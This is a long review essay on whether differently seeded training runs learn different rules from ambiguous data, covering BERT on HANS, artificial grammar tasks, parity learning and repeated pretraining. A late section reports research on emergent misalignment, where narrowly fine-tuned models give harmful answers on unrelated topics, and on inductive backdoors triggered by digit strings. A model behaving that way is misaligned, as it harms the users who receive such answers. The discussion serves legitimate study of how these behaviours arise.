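The argument from seeds works only if the runs fit the data equally well. An appendix by Juneja and colleagues shows that the clusters differ on ordinary test data too, although the 100 runs all scored within a narrow range, from 83.6% to 84.8%.

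| Training data | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | QQP, F1 score | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, F1 score | 43.6% | 42.4% |

(The F1 score combines the share of duplicates a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are correct. PAWS-QQP consists of questions with rearranged words.)

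Half a point on MNLI is about 49 pairs out of 9,815, which is small but 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. On QQP, the difference is seven times that standard deviation, and ordinary test scores even predicted the clusters better than scores on the rearranged questions did.

Juneja and colleagues considered whether the smaller cluster simply contains worse models. They rejected this explanation for MNLI because HANS separates the clusters more clearly than MNLI does, and because runs that do well on constituent pairs tend to do worse on MNLI. They also fine-tuned BERT 48 times on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. One run was outside the main basin. Its ordinary score almost matched the others' average (0.600 against 0.601), but it scored better on sentences from other sources (0.576 against 0.537). This is the clearest case of equal fit and different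 behaviour in their study, but it is a single run.

The difference in fit greatly affects the argument about priors. If both clusters fit the training data equally well, an 88-to-12 split would imply that the slope times the complexity gap is about 2.9 bits in favour of the syntax-aware rule, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 4. But if runs in the larger cluster gave the correct training answers probabilities that were 0.1% higher on average, that would favour them by hundreds of bits over hundreds of thousands of training pairs. A learner that weighed prior and fit as the odds formula requires would then almost never land in the smaller cluster.

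Juneja and colleagues measured these scores on validation pairs, so the gap in training fit may be smaller or absent. If the gap exists, the 12 runs are evidence that fine-tuning gets stuck and show little about which functions the prior favours.

Two other results suggest that the clusters depend on the training procedure. When Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before adjusting the rest of the network, the clear division into clusters disappeared. This first stage has a single best solution, so all the runs should begin the second stage from nearly the same place. The division also disappeared with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, and which did better on the lexical-overlap pairs. Neither change affects the architecture, so a preference built into the architecture cannot by itself explain why BERT's runs split.

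### The last quarter of the network

Fine-tuning can change all of BERT's layers, but the two kinds of run differed mainly in the layers near the end. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on lexical overlap and stitched them together in pairs. A stitched model uses the early layers of one model and the later layers of another. If both models represent sentences the same way where they join, the stitched model should work about as well as the originals.

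Stitched models that switched from one model to the other at an early layer lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, whether or not both parts came from the same group. When more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, stitched models lost considerable accuracy if their parts came from different groups, but still almost none if they came from the same group. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs also showed the difference between the groups at this depth.

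The 100 runs therefore seem to share most of their processing, which they inherited from pretraining, and to differ in how the last few layers use it. This limits what we can learn from them about simplicity, because a rule based on syntax may need few extra bits if the earlier layers already represent syntax. Brown and colleagues compared only the extremes, so their result does not show whether the late layers of the many runs in between also fall into two groups.

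### Repetitions and newer models

Later experiments also found low average accuracy on HANS, but the exact figure varied. Junghyun Min, who co-wrote the original paper, repeated the experiment with colleagues in 2025, using ten seeds. Their models again got 84% on MNLI, but answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the HANS pairs and averaged only 52% accuracy on them. That average was 57% in the original experiment and about 62% in Zhou and colleagues' runs. With a standard deviation of one or two points between seeds, averages over ten runs should rarely differ by five points or more, so differences in code or settings probably changed the HANS average more than the seeds did.

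Such steady in-distribution scores are less typical of fine-tuning in general. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on several standard language tasks. On COPA, a small test of reasoning about causes, the scores had a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. When in-distribution scores vary this much, differences on unfamiliar inputs may only mean that some runs learned the task badly.

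*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of ways to merge fine-tuned models, includes straight-line tests on two pairs of runs with different seeds. One pair had a small barrier of 0.7 points of accuracy, and the other had no detectable barrier. The two runs in the first pair disagreed on 8.3% of decisions, and the model halfway between them disagreed with each on a little over 4%, so behaviour changed gradually along the line. Two pairs are too few to rule out a rare second basin. If runs fell into two basins in the same 88-to-12 proportion as BERT's, there would be about a 62% chance that neither pair was split between them.

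*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) supports the link between basins and generalization in a different setting. It used one set of add-on weights trained in English and another trained in a second language, and tested mixtures of the two in the second language. For entailment and question answering, the English weights worked well in the second language and no barrier appeared. For mathematics, the straight-line connection between the two sets broke down.

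Other models also rely on overlap. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger models on HANS pairs, with eight worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. GPT-4 got 97% of the entailed pairs right but only 64% of the non-entailed pairs. Llama 2 got 94% and 68%, and its score on the non-entailed pairs fell to 51% when the prompt asked for written reasoning first. These non-entailed scores are all far above the BERT runs' averages, so the heuristics were weaker in these models but still present. The study did not retrain any model with new seeds, so its results show a shared leaning towards overlap but not how much that leaning varies from run to run.

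## Training from scratch on sentences that fit two grammar rules

All 100 BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights, and their two clusters may not have fitted the training data equally well. Experiments on grammar tasks avoid the first problem by training networks from scratch. The experimenters also generate every sentence, so they can leave out all the examples where the competing rules give different answers, which makes an unequal fit less likely.

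### Six architectures, 100 runs each

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 recurrent networks to form questions in a small artificial version of English. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. They compared three designs for the update step (SRN, GRU and LSTM), each with and without attention, which gives the network access to its earlier states while it writes its answer. They trained each of the six resulting architectures 100 times on each of two versions of the language.

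The networks also learned to copy statements unchanged, including ones like "my walrus that will eat can giggle", for which the two rules produce different questions. The training set contained no questions made from these statements. Without the copying task, a network might reasonably have treated such sentences as impossible.

The best architecture got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right, so McCoy and colleagues scored just the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved. GRUs without attention moved the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time. GRUs with attention strongly favoured the main auxiliary, although individual runs varied. Most LSTMs moved the first auxiliary, but one of the 100 LSTMs with attention scored almost perfectly on the main one. Training only ten of them would have left a 90% chance of missing it. SRNs showed little preference and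 often began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the sentence.

The first word of a network's question is weak evidence that the network has learned the whole rule. To follow "move the main auxiliary", a network must put that auxiliary at the front and delete it from its old position. GRUs with attention did both in only 3% of their answers. In 21%, they put the main auxiliary in front and deleted nothing, a common mistake among children learning English. In 24%, they put the main auxiliary in front but deleted the other one, which gives "could his newt who giggle could swim". An earlier study of children had never observed that mistake. These networks had learned something about which auxiliary comes first in a question, but not the English rule.

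### A second task

In their 2020 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that small design choices could reverse a model's preference between the two rules. GRUs had a median score of 78% for the main auxiliary with one kind of attention and 17% with another. Across seeds, scores for SRNs with the second kind of attention ranged from 17% to 90%, with a median of 64%.

The follow-up added a task in which the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", the correct rule makes the verb agree with its subject, the zebra, and produces "swims". A rule based on word order makes it agree with the nearest noun before it, the yaks, and produces "swim". The training sentences again fitted both rules. Every ordinary recurrent architecture that learned the task favoured the nearest noun, with median scores between 0% and 5%, and this included the architectures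 that had favoured the main auxiliary in questions. (A median near 0% guarantees only that about half the runs behaved this way, so it could hide some exceptions.)

The only kind of network that favoured sentence structure on both tasks was given a correct grammatical tree with each sentence, and its computations followed the tree's branches. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on verbs. With incorrect trees, these scores fell to 5% and 7%.

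McCoy and colleagues also checked that the networks could learn the rules they had passed over. When the training data fit only one of the two question rules, both ordinary GRUs and tree-based networks learned that rule, whichever it was, with 100% first-word accuracy. Their behaviour on ambiguous data therefore reflects a preference rather than an inability to learn the other rule. If that preference is for simplicity, then for some GRUs the simpler rule must be the one based on sentence structure for questions but the one based on word order for verbs, which is possible but not something we could
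 have predicted from the rules themselves.

### Late switches

Later experiments used transformers, the architecture of current language models. Transformers rely on attention and have no recurrent state. Two groups concluded that transformers trained from scratch on these tasks follow word order. Both groups stopped training once accuracy on ordinary validation sentences levelled off.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, continued training to 300,000 steps. Accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules kept rising long after ordinary accuracy had stopped improving. Between the earlier stopping point and the end of training, the average for their best networks rose from under 40% to approaching 90% on questions, and from under 50% to approaching 80% on verbs. They call this late change structural grokking, because the network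 moves to a rule based on sentence structure long after it has fitted the training data.

They trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from two layers to ten, and counted a run as a success if its accuracy ever passed 80%, even if it later fell. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Even after such long training, the seeds did not fully agree.

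### Fifty seeds and a controlled mixture

The unicorn sentences come from the most detailed study of this variation, which Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025) published in revised form as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*. They trained small transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps, using the same 50 seeds for each of their main data sets. Every question network reached 100% on in-distribution validation questions.

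In their first set of experiments, Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied only the statements that the networks had to copy. In a center-embedded statement, a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". In a right-branching statement, any extra clause comes at the end. Copying requires neither question rule, so either kind of statement left the questions ambiguous.

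| Copied statements | Result on questions that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| None | No run scores above 75% |
| Right-branching only | No run scores above 75%, and typical scores are near 25% |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Runs consistently score 0% |
| 10% right-branching, 90% center-embedded | Stable runs end near 0% or near 100%, and others oscillate |
| Center-embedded only | Strong preference for the main auxiliary |

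Without center-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds learned either the hierarchical rule, based on sentence structure, or the linear rule, based on word order. The score of 25% is what random guessing would give, whereas following the linear rule would give 0%. Adding 500 center-embedded statements to 49,500 right-branching ones made the runs agree on the linear rule. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the added variety. Right-branching statements always have the main auxiliary in the same place relative to the subject, so training on them alone does little to push a network toward a general rule.

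Center-embedded statements probably favour the hierarchical rule because these networks learn to predict every word, including those in the statement. To predict "are" after "The keys that unlock the cabinet", a network has to connect the verb with "keys" across the clause between them. It can then use the same ability to find the main auxiliary in a question.

In the verb task, networks trained mostly on right-branching sentences still made the verb agree with its subject in "The keys that unlock the cabinet", but in phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" they tended to follow the nearest noun. They made the verb agree with its subject in both only when trained on enough center-embedded sentences. A single network can thus follow different rules for different sentence types, and a test containing only one type would miss this.

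### Telling a settled run from an unsettled one

Two runs can finish with the same score after very different histories. To measure this, Qin and colleagues recorded each run's out-of-distribution accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

total variation = (1/number of checkpoints) × Σ |Accᵢ − Accᵢ₋₁|.

A run of 300,000 steps has 150 checkpoints. If its accuracy rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there, the total variation is 1/150, or about 0.007. If accuracy jumps between 40% and 60% from each checkpoint to the next, the total variation is 0.2, thirty times as high.

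In the experiments with different mixtures of statements, every stable run (one with low total variation) ended at 0% or 100%. More runs were unstable when the data was mixed than when one kind of statement dominated. When the mixture favoured neither rule, the stable runs formed a cluster at each extreme.

But low total variation does not always mean a network has learned a general rule. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues used 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements and varied only the number of distinct syntax trees among the statements. Two sentences have the same tree if they differ only in vocabulary, like "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples". The researchers counted a run as committed to a rule if it ended above 95% or below 5%.

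| Distinct syntax trees | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 5 | Fairly stable | Networks memorize sentence patterns and few commit to a rule |
| About 5 to 20 | Unstable | Some runs commit and others do not |
| 50 or more | Most stable | Most runs commit to the hierarchical rule |

Networks that had copied statements with only one tree moved the correct auxiliary in sentences with that tree or a similar one. On very different trees, their accuracy fell to about 25%, even though the runs were stable and had fitted the training data. A single pattern takes little to describe, which fits Qin and colleagues' suggestion to treat memorization as another rule that networks adopt when it is the simplest way to capture the training data.

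### The same rules, opposite odds

The odds formula converts a split between runs into an estimate of the slope times the complexity gap. With 99% right-branching statements, runs consistently ended with the linear rule. If that means all 50 runs, the odds favouring that rule were at least about 16 to 1, and the product was at least 4 bits. With center-embedded statements alone, the preference reversed. Qin and colleagues plot the runs for the intermediate mixtures but don't count how many ended with each rule, so the product can't be calculated exactly for those mixtures. An even split would put it near zero.

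The architecture, the seeds and the questions were all the same, and only the data changed. Depending on the data, the runs agreed on one rule, agreed on the other, or disagreed. The product of the slope and the gap therefore changed sign, which it could not have done if both were fixed properties of the network and the two rules.

A simplicity prior could explain part of this evidence, because it applies to the whole function that a network learns, including how it predicts the copied statements. If those statements already require the network to track sentence structure, the hierarchical question rule adds few bits. So changing the statements can change which complete function is simplest.

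The reply is less convincing for two mixtures that contain the same kinds of sentence. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs learned one rule and some learned the other, while with 99% they learned the linear rule. A function that handles both kinds of statement correctly fits both data sets. The ideal word probabilities differ between the mixtures, but that does not obviously change which question rule is shorter. If training simply sampled from the prior among functions that fit, the two mixtures should have produced similar splits between the rules.

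Differences in fit may explain why they did not. A network gains little from tracking sentence structure if only 500 statements need it, and much more if 45,000 do. The perfect validation scores don't rule this out, because the validation set contained only questions. Path dependence is another possible explanation, because common kinds of sentences influence the weights earlier and more often than rare ones. In either case, the split between runs depends on more than the prior.

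The timing of the split supports the same conclusion. Qin and colleagues plotted 30 runs on the original question data, and every run reached 0% accuracy soon after its training loss levelled off. Thirty out of 30 would imply odds of at least 9.5 to 1 for the linear rule. Accuracy began to rise only later, with large swings and large differences between seeds. The seeds would have appeared to agree if training had stopped at the first good fit, so extra training created the disagreement here.

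Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) propose in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is simpler. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why networks learn the rule second, or why only some runs learn it. Their objection is strong against a sharp prior that training follows closely, but weaker against a mild preference that takes effect slowly, which could produce both the delay and the variation between runs.

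### Has an oscillating run chosen a rule?

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the two clusters are clear only after the unstable runs are excluded. The scoring might create some of the separation, because a small change in the weights can flip many answers at once when a network is almost evenly balanced between two auxiliaries. Runs that strongly favour one auxiliary would look stable and end near 0% or 100%. But a run that stayed at 60% would also have counted as stable, and the experiments with mixed statements produced no such runs.

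The odds depend heavily on how the unstable runs are counted. Suppose 10 of 50 runs settle on the hierarchical rule, 5 settle on the linear rule and 35 oscillate. Counting only the settled runs gives odds of 2 to 1, or a product of 1 bit, but leaves out 70% of the evidence. Assigning each oscillating run to the rule closest to its final score would make the odds depend on when training happened to stop.

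A run whose accuracy is passing through 60% is not applying either rule systematically, so it is better to treat oscillation as a third outcome. Oscillation counts against the prediction that training reliably ends with the simplest rule. Unlike an even split among runs that settled on a rule, it does not indicate that the two rules are about equally probable.

If training wanders among functions that fit equally well, a single run may be sampling from them over time, and the share of time it spends near each rule would estimate the odds of learning that rule. The share of time that long runs spend near a rule should then match the share of seeds that end up near it. The checkpoints that Qin and colleagues used for total variation would allow a first test. However, some runs kept swinging even as the training steps shrank towards zero, when wandering should slow down. These runs also look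 quite unlike the BERT runs near the middle of a basin, which moved further in as fine-tuning continued.

### From artificial sentences to ordinary language

Researchers still use the ambiguous-data design. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to German questions, among other tasks, with 100,000 training examples per task. The design is useful because it lets researchers control what a model can learn from the training questions.

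The same control makes it difficult to say how much seeds should disagree on ordinary text. Qin and colleagues trained their networks on sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words and a short list of grammatical patterns. Ordinary text contains far more kinds of sentence, including some that fit only one of the two rules. Runs might agree on it, as they do on other diverse data sets, or disagree, as they do on data sets that mix simple and complex sentences. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on speech to children later formed questions hierarchically. That work suggests that ordinary language favours the hierarchical rule on average, but it doesn't show how many individual runs learn that rule.

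*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found mostly small differences between seeds on a wider range of grammar. It tested language models on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, with three seeds each. It measured disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest of the three seeds' learning scores, which were calculated from accuracy. The median gap was 0.020, and 90% of the gaps were at most 0.160. Gaps tended to be larger on phenomena where the models were less accurate. Three seeds give little information about any one phenomenon, but the results across all 3,264 combinations of phenomenon and configuration make widespread large disagreement unlikely.

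*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) describes models that try to discover a grammar from unlabelled sentences. Across four groups of 24 models, with only the seed changing within a group, the share of valid analyses on held-out data ranged from 1% to 100%. The paper suggests that different seeds lead to different local optima. Many of these runs had not solved the task, so the spread is evidence of an unreliable search more than of a choice between rules that fit equally well.

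### Learning a rule before memorizing the data

Runs can also differ in when they learn a rule. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained networks to generate black-and-white images of 36 pixels. The pixels were divided into groups, and each group had to contain an even number of black pixels. They recorded the training step at which more than 90% of a network's images obeyed this parity rule, and the step at which more than 10% were copies of training images. Between these two steps, the network produces images that are valid and new.

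With 4,096 training images, diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise) learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They did not learn it within a million steps for groups of nine or more. Memorization began at about the same time for every group size, and began later with more training images. Wang and colleagues fitted its onset as roughly 35 × N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of images.

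Repeated runs at 32,768 and 65,536 images agreed closely for groups of four, but not for groups of six, which were near the limit of what these networks could learn. With 4,096 images, two of three diffusion models learned the rule at around 100,000 steps, while the third began memorizing without learning it. Networks that generated one pixel at a time learned the rule after about 2,000 to 20,000 steps. With 65,536 images, only one of three diffusion models learned the rule.

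Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, since two successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 9% to 99%. The failures with 65,536 images may also be unfinished runs, because the fitted formula predicts that memorization starts at about 11 million steps and training lasted one million. These runs differed in whether they learned a rule in the time available, not in which of two short rules they learned. That difference could arise even if the rule had a very high prior probability.

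Program length does not predict how hard these rules are to learn. A program that checks parity in groups of six is hardly longer than one for groups of four, yet the networks learned one reliably and the other only sometimes. They also learned to draw images with an exact number of pixels switched on about as quickly as they learned parity in groups of two, although that number depends on all 36 pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic, since a total only requires adding pixel values, while parity requires multiplying all the values in a group. A complexity measure suited to these networks would therefore have to assign very different values to two parity rules whose programs are almost the same length.

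## Repeated runs of larger language models

The grammar and parity networks are thousands of times smaller than current language models, so the variation in their learned rules might disappear at larger sizes. If larger networks reliably learned the same rule from every seed, a defender of the sharp prior could dismiss the small-network results as failures of search.

### Hundreds of seeds on arithmetic

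Some skills seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, but most plots of these jumps show only one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues argue that many of the jumps come from chance differences between runs. They trained hundreds of small transformers at each size to see the full spread of outcomes.

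The addition experiment used 200 seeds per size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting experiment used 250 seeds per size. The networks learned to write out every whole number between two given numbers. They trained on sequences of up to 30 and were tested on sequences of 60.

The smallest networks all failed on the longer problems. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. The share of successful runs changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one network per size would see a sudden jump whenever consecutive networks came from different clusters. At the largest sizes, the low-accuracy cluster disappeared for counting but remained for addition. As the counting networks became wider, the share of successful runs fell before it rose again.

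The scoring could have created these clusters, because one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. A network that gets each digit right 95% of the time would complete only about 13% of 40-digit answers correctly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, which takes the loss on the worst symbol in each answer and averages it over all the answers:

error = (1/number of answers) × Σ (largest loss on any symbol in the answer).

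The clusters remained, so the accuracy threshold did not create them.

### Replacing the last layer

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with about 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They randomized the weights in the last attention layer and in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. They then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

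This method serves as a substitute for full retraining because each run rebuilds the end of the network from a different random start. The researchers suggest that skills compete for space in a small model, and that the initial weights and the order of the data influence which skills the model learns. Adding randomness at the end of the network is sensible because the BERT runs also differed mainly in their last few layers. But all 80 runs inherit the same earlier layers, so they don't measure how much those layers would vary if pretraining started again. The method could also exaggerate variation, because it damages a working model and then gives it too little data to recover its original exam score.

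When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. Random guessing scores 25%, so a score near 0% means the model did not produce answers in the required format.

The 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or better in every run with 10% exam questions. At lower shares, its runs also split into clusters, in experiments with 20 seeds per mixture. Greater size therefore seems to have lowered the amount of exam data at which runs begin to agree, without removing the variation. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice.

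### Missing skills and rival rules

The argument from seeds works only if the runs fit the training data equally well, and the exam runs did not. The training mixture contained exam questions, so models that could not answer in the right format had failed to learn part of their training data. Such models also had higher loss on exam questions. The overall training loss, which formed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, could easily hide this failure because exam questions were only a tenth of the mixture.

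Experiments on length generalization come closer to testing for a sharp simplicity prior. Zhao and colleagues trained every arithmetic network until it stopped improving on the training lengths. Those lengths are compatible both with a method that works for numbers of any size and with one that fails soon after 35 digits. An ordinary program for addition needs no limit on the number of digits, so the failing runs seem to have learned a function that takes a longer program to write. This is some evidence against a sharp prior based on program length. However, a low score does not show that the failing runs share a rule, and program length may be a poor guide to what is simple for a transformer. Single-layer counting networks had nearly perfect accuracy on the training lengths, but every seed failed at length 60, regardless of the network's width.

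The question task from the grammar experiments is the clearest test of rival rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds at each of several depths, with center-embedded sentences making up 90% of the copied statements. Three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70% on the questions that separate the rules, so few of them applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most runs reached 100% and some ended at 0%. The larger networks were more systematic but still differed in which auxiliary they moved. Some runs moved the first auxiliary even when every copied statement was center-embedded.

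A split like this suggests a modest preference. But the six-layer networks have only about 19 million weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about models with billions.

### Repeated pretraining

Before 2021, most studies of BERT used the single copy that Google had released, so researchers could not tell which of its behaviors came from the training method and which from chance in that one run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, changing the initial weights and the order of examples each time.

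Sellam and colleagues tested these models on sentences about 60 occupations, in which the model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was steady across the 25 seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2, but the correlation between each model's tendency to link occupations with men or women and American employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Models with similar accuracy therefore relied on a gender stereotype to very different degrees. The researchers trained five separate final classifiers for each pretrained model, which allowed them to attribute a large part of the variation to pretraining.

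They then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the range narrowed to between 0.0 and 0.4. The correlation varied more across seeds when the text left the stereotype available as a cue.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a family of openly published models that generate text. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Test accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-weight runs whose loss had suddenly spiked during training, which looks more like an accident of optimization than the choice of a different rule.

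Individual answers varied more than the scores did. van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models that each got half the questions right, with unrelated errors, would give the same answer only a third of the time. The runs therefore had much in common, but they became less alike as they improved.

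The runs also varied widely on measures of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, such as ones with too few questions, rather than to real differences between models. The stereotype result for BERT also calls for some caution, since it rests on 60 occupations.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained from five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size. The models grew more alike between about steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, although every model's predictions kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Differences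 were greatest on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Runs of larger models could agree more closely without having stronger preferences between rival rules. The test text came from the same source as the training text, and, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, models that fitted their source perfectly would all give the same probabilities. Larger models fit better, so they should agree more on such text.

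The close agreement between seeds in *From Parallels to Divergence* poses a similar problem. The study's 124-million-weight models learned artificial languages that differ partly in how they treat action nominals, which are noun phrases that describe an event, like "John's destruction of the city". On the study's 0-to-1 learning score, the best and worst of three seeds differed by 0.061 on average. For models that do well above chance, this is about three percentage points of accuracy, and unrelated errors alone could produce a gap that large on tests of 100 sentence pairs.

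The score compresses accuracies below chance into a narrow range, so it hides most differences in which wrong rule a model follows. The scores of a run that guesses (50% accuracy) and a run that always prefers the ungrammatical sentence (0%) differ by only 0.07. The training sentences also follow a definite grammar, so the experiment was not designed to test learning from ambiguous data.

### Narrow fine-tuning of current models

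Recent work on fine-tuning uses much larger models, and its training data is often ambiguous, even when the researchers do not describe it that way. If every training example shows a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, for instance, the data fit both the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine" and the broad rule "give bad advice about everything". Models trained on such examples often become harmful on unrelated subjects too, a result called emergent misalignment.

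The broad behaviour weakens gradually as prompts become less like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion weights in 12 combinations of model and data set. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each model's internal representation of the training data and its representation of each of 822 test prompts. Prompts further from the training data drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The models' behaviour thus falls somewhere between the narrow rule and the broad one.

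*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment in fine-tuned models depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. Changing the format of the examples from advice to code, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, though the content stayed the same. Small differences in the examples can therefore make two fine-tuned models generalize differently, so a fair comparison of seeds has to keep even the format fixed.

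Some evidence suggests that the broad behaviour is hard to avoid once the data are fixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to try to reach other solutions. They found no strong run that fit the training data at least as well and behaved better on unrelated questions. This favours a single dominant solution, although changing the schedule tests only some of the ways training could go differently.

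Another experiment did find a split between seeds. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model trained to imitate American presidents in response to strings of digits. A number in a fixed position identifies the president, so the "16" in "57201609" stands for the sixteenth, Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could work out their strings. It succeeded with only some seeds. The successful runs went from chance to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in training loss.

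The general rule and a memorized list matching strings to presidents both fit the training strings. A pretrained model has already learned the order of the presidents, so the general rule should take few extra bits, whereas a list needs an entry for each string. If the failing runs memorized the strings, they learned what looks like the more complex function, which would be evidence against a sharp prior that training follows closely. However, those runs might have switched to the general rule with more training, as some of the grammar networks did long after fitting their training data.

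### The missing frontier runs

Nobody repeats frontier-scale training a hundred times. Training even one MultiBERT, which has about 110 million weights, took four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips. The largest repeated pretraining that van der Wal and colleagues mention is another group's ten runs of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Comparing successive commercial models can't isolate the effect of the seed, because companies also change the data and the design between releases.

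With so few runs, even complete agreement would be weak evidence. The table gives the 95% lower confidence bound on the odds that a run learns the shared rule, assuming all the runs agree.

| Runs | Example | Lowest odds if all runs chose the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One language in *From Parallels to Divergence* | Cannot rule out even odds |
| 10 | One size of Pythia, or Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | 2.9 to 1 |
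| 25 | The MultiBERTs | 7.9 to 1 |
| 80 | One Qwen2.5 mixture | 26 to 1 |

Disagreement between two runs would be far more informative than agreement. If a sharp prior gave odds of 1,000 to 1 for the simpler rule and training sampled from it, the runs would learn different rules in only about one in 500 pairs. A company that trained the same frontier model twice and found a clear split on ambiguous data would have strong evidence that the prior was not that sharp or that training did not sample from it. If the two models agreed, the company would learn almost nothing about how sharp the prior was.

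## Working out which of two rules is simpler

A split between seeds counts against a sharp simplicity prior only if one of the rules is clearly simpler than the other. For the two question rules, Ahuja and colleagues argue that "move the first auxiliary" only appears simpler than "move the main auxiliary". It appears simpler because someone could follow it by reading from left to right and stopping at the first helping verb, whereas the other rule requires knowing which clause is inside which. But a language model has to predict every word in its training sentences, and the simplest grammar that does this may treat clauses as units.

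Intuition is little help on other tasks either. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks on nine-letter strings such as "aaaabaaaa", for which the correct output was the middle letter. "Output the middle letter" and "output the fifth letter" both fit, and neither is obviously simpler. They trained each architecture with 100 seeds and tested it on strings of other lengths. All the convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small sliding windows, output the fifth letter. None of the transformers followed that rule consistently, and 69 of them always output the middle letter. Low dropout also shifted networks towards the fifth letter.

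Writing the rules in a formal language lets us count symbols instead of relying on intuition, but the count depends on the language. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) gives an example from logic. There are 65,536 ways to sort objects into two groups using four yes-or-no properties. A language with nine logical operators can express each of them in at most eight symbols, while a language with only "or" and "not" needs up to 35.

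### A grammar for each rule

Ahuja and colleagues chose their formal language without reference to what any network had learned. The task in their study was to continue present-tense sentences. After "my zebra by the yaks", the hierarchical rule gives "swims" and the linear rule gives "swim".

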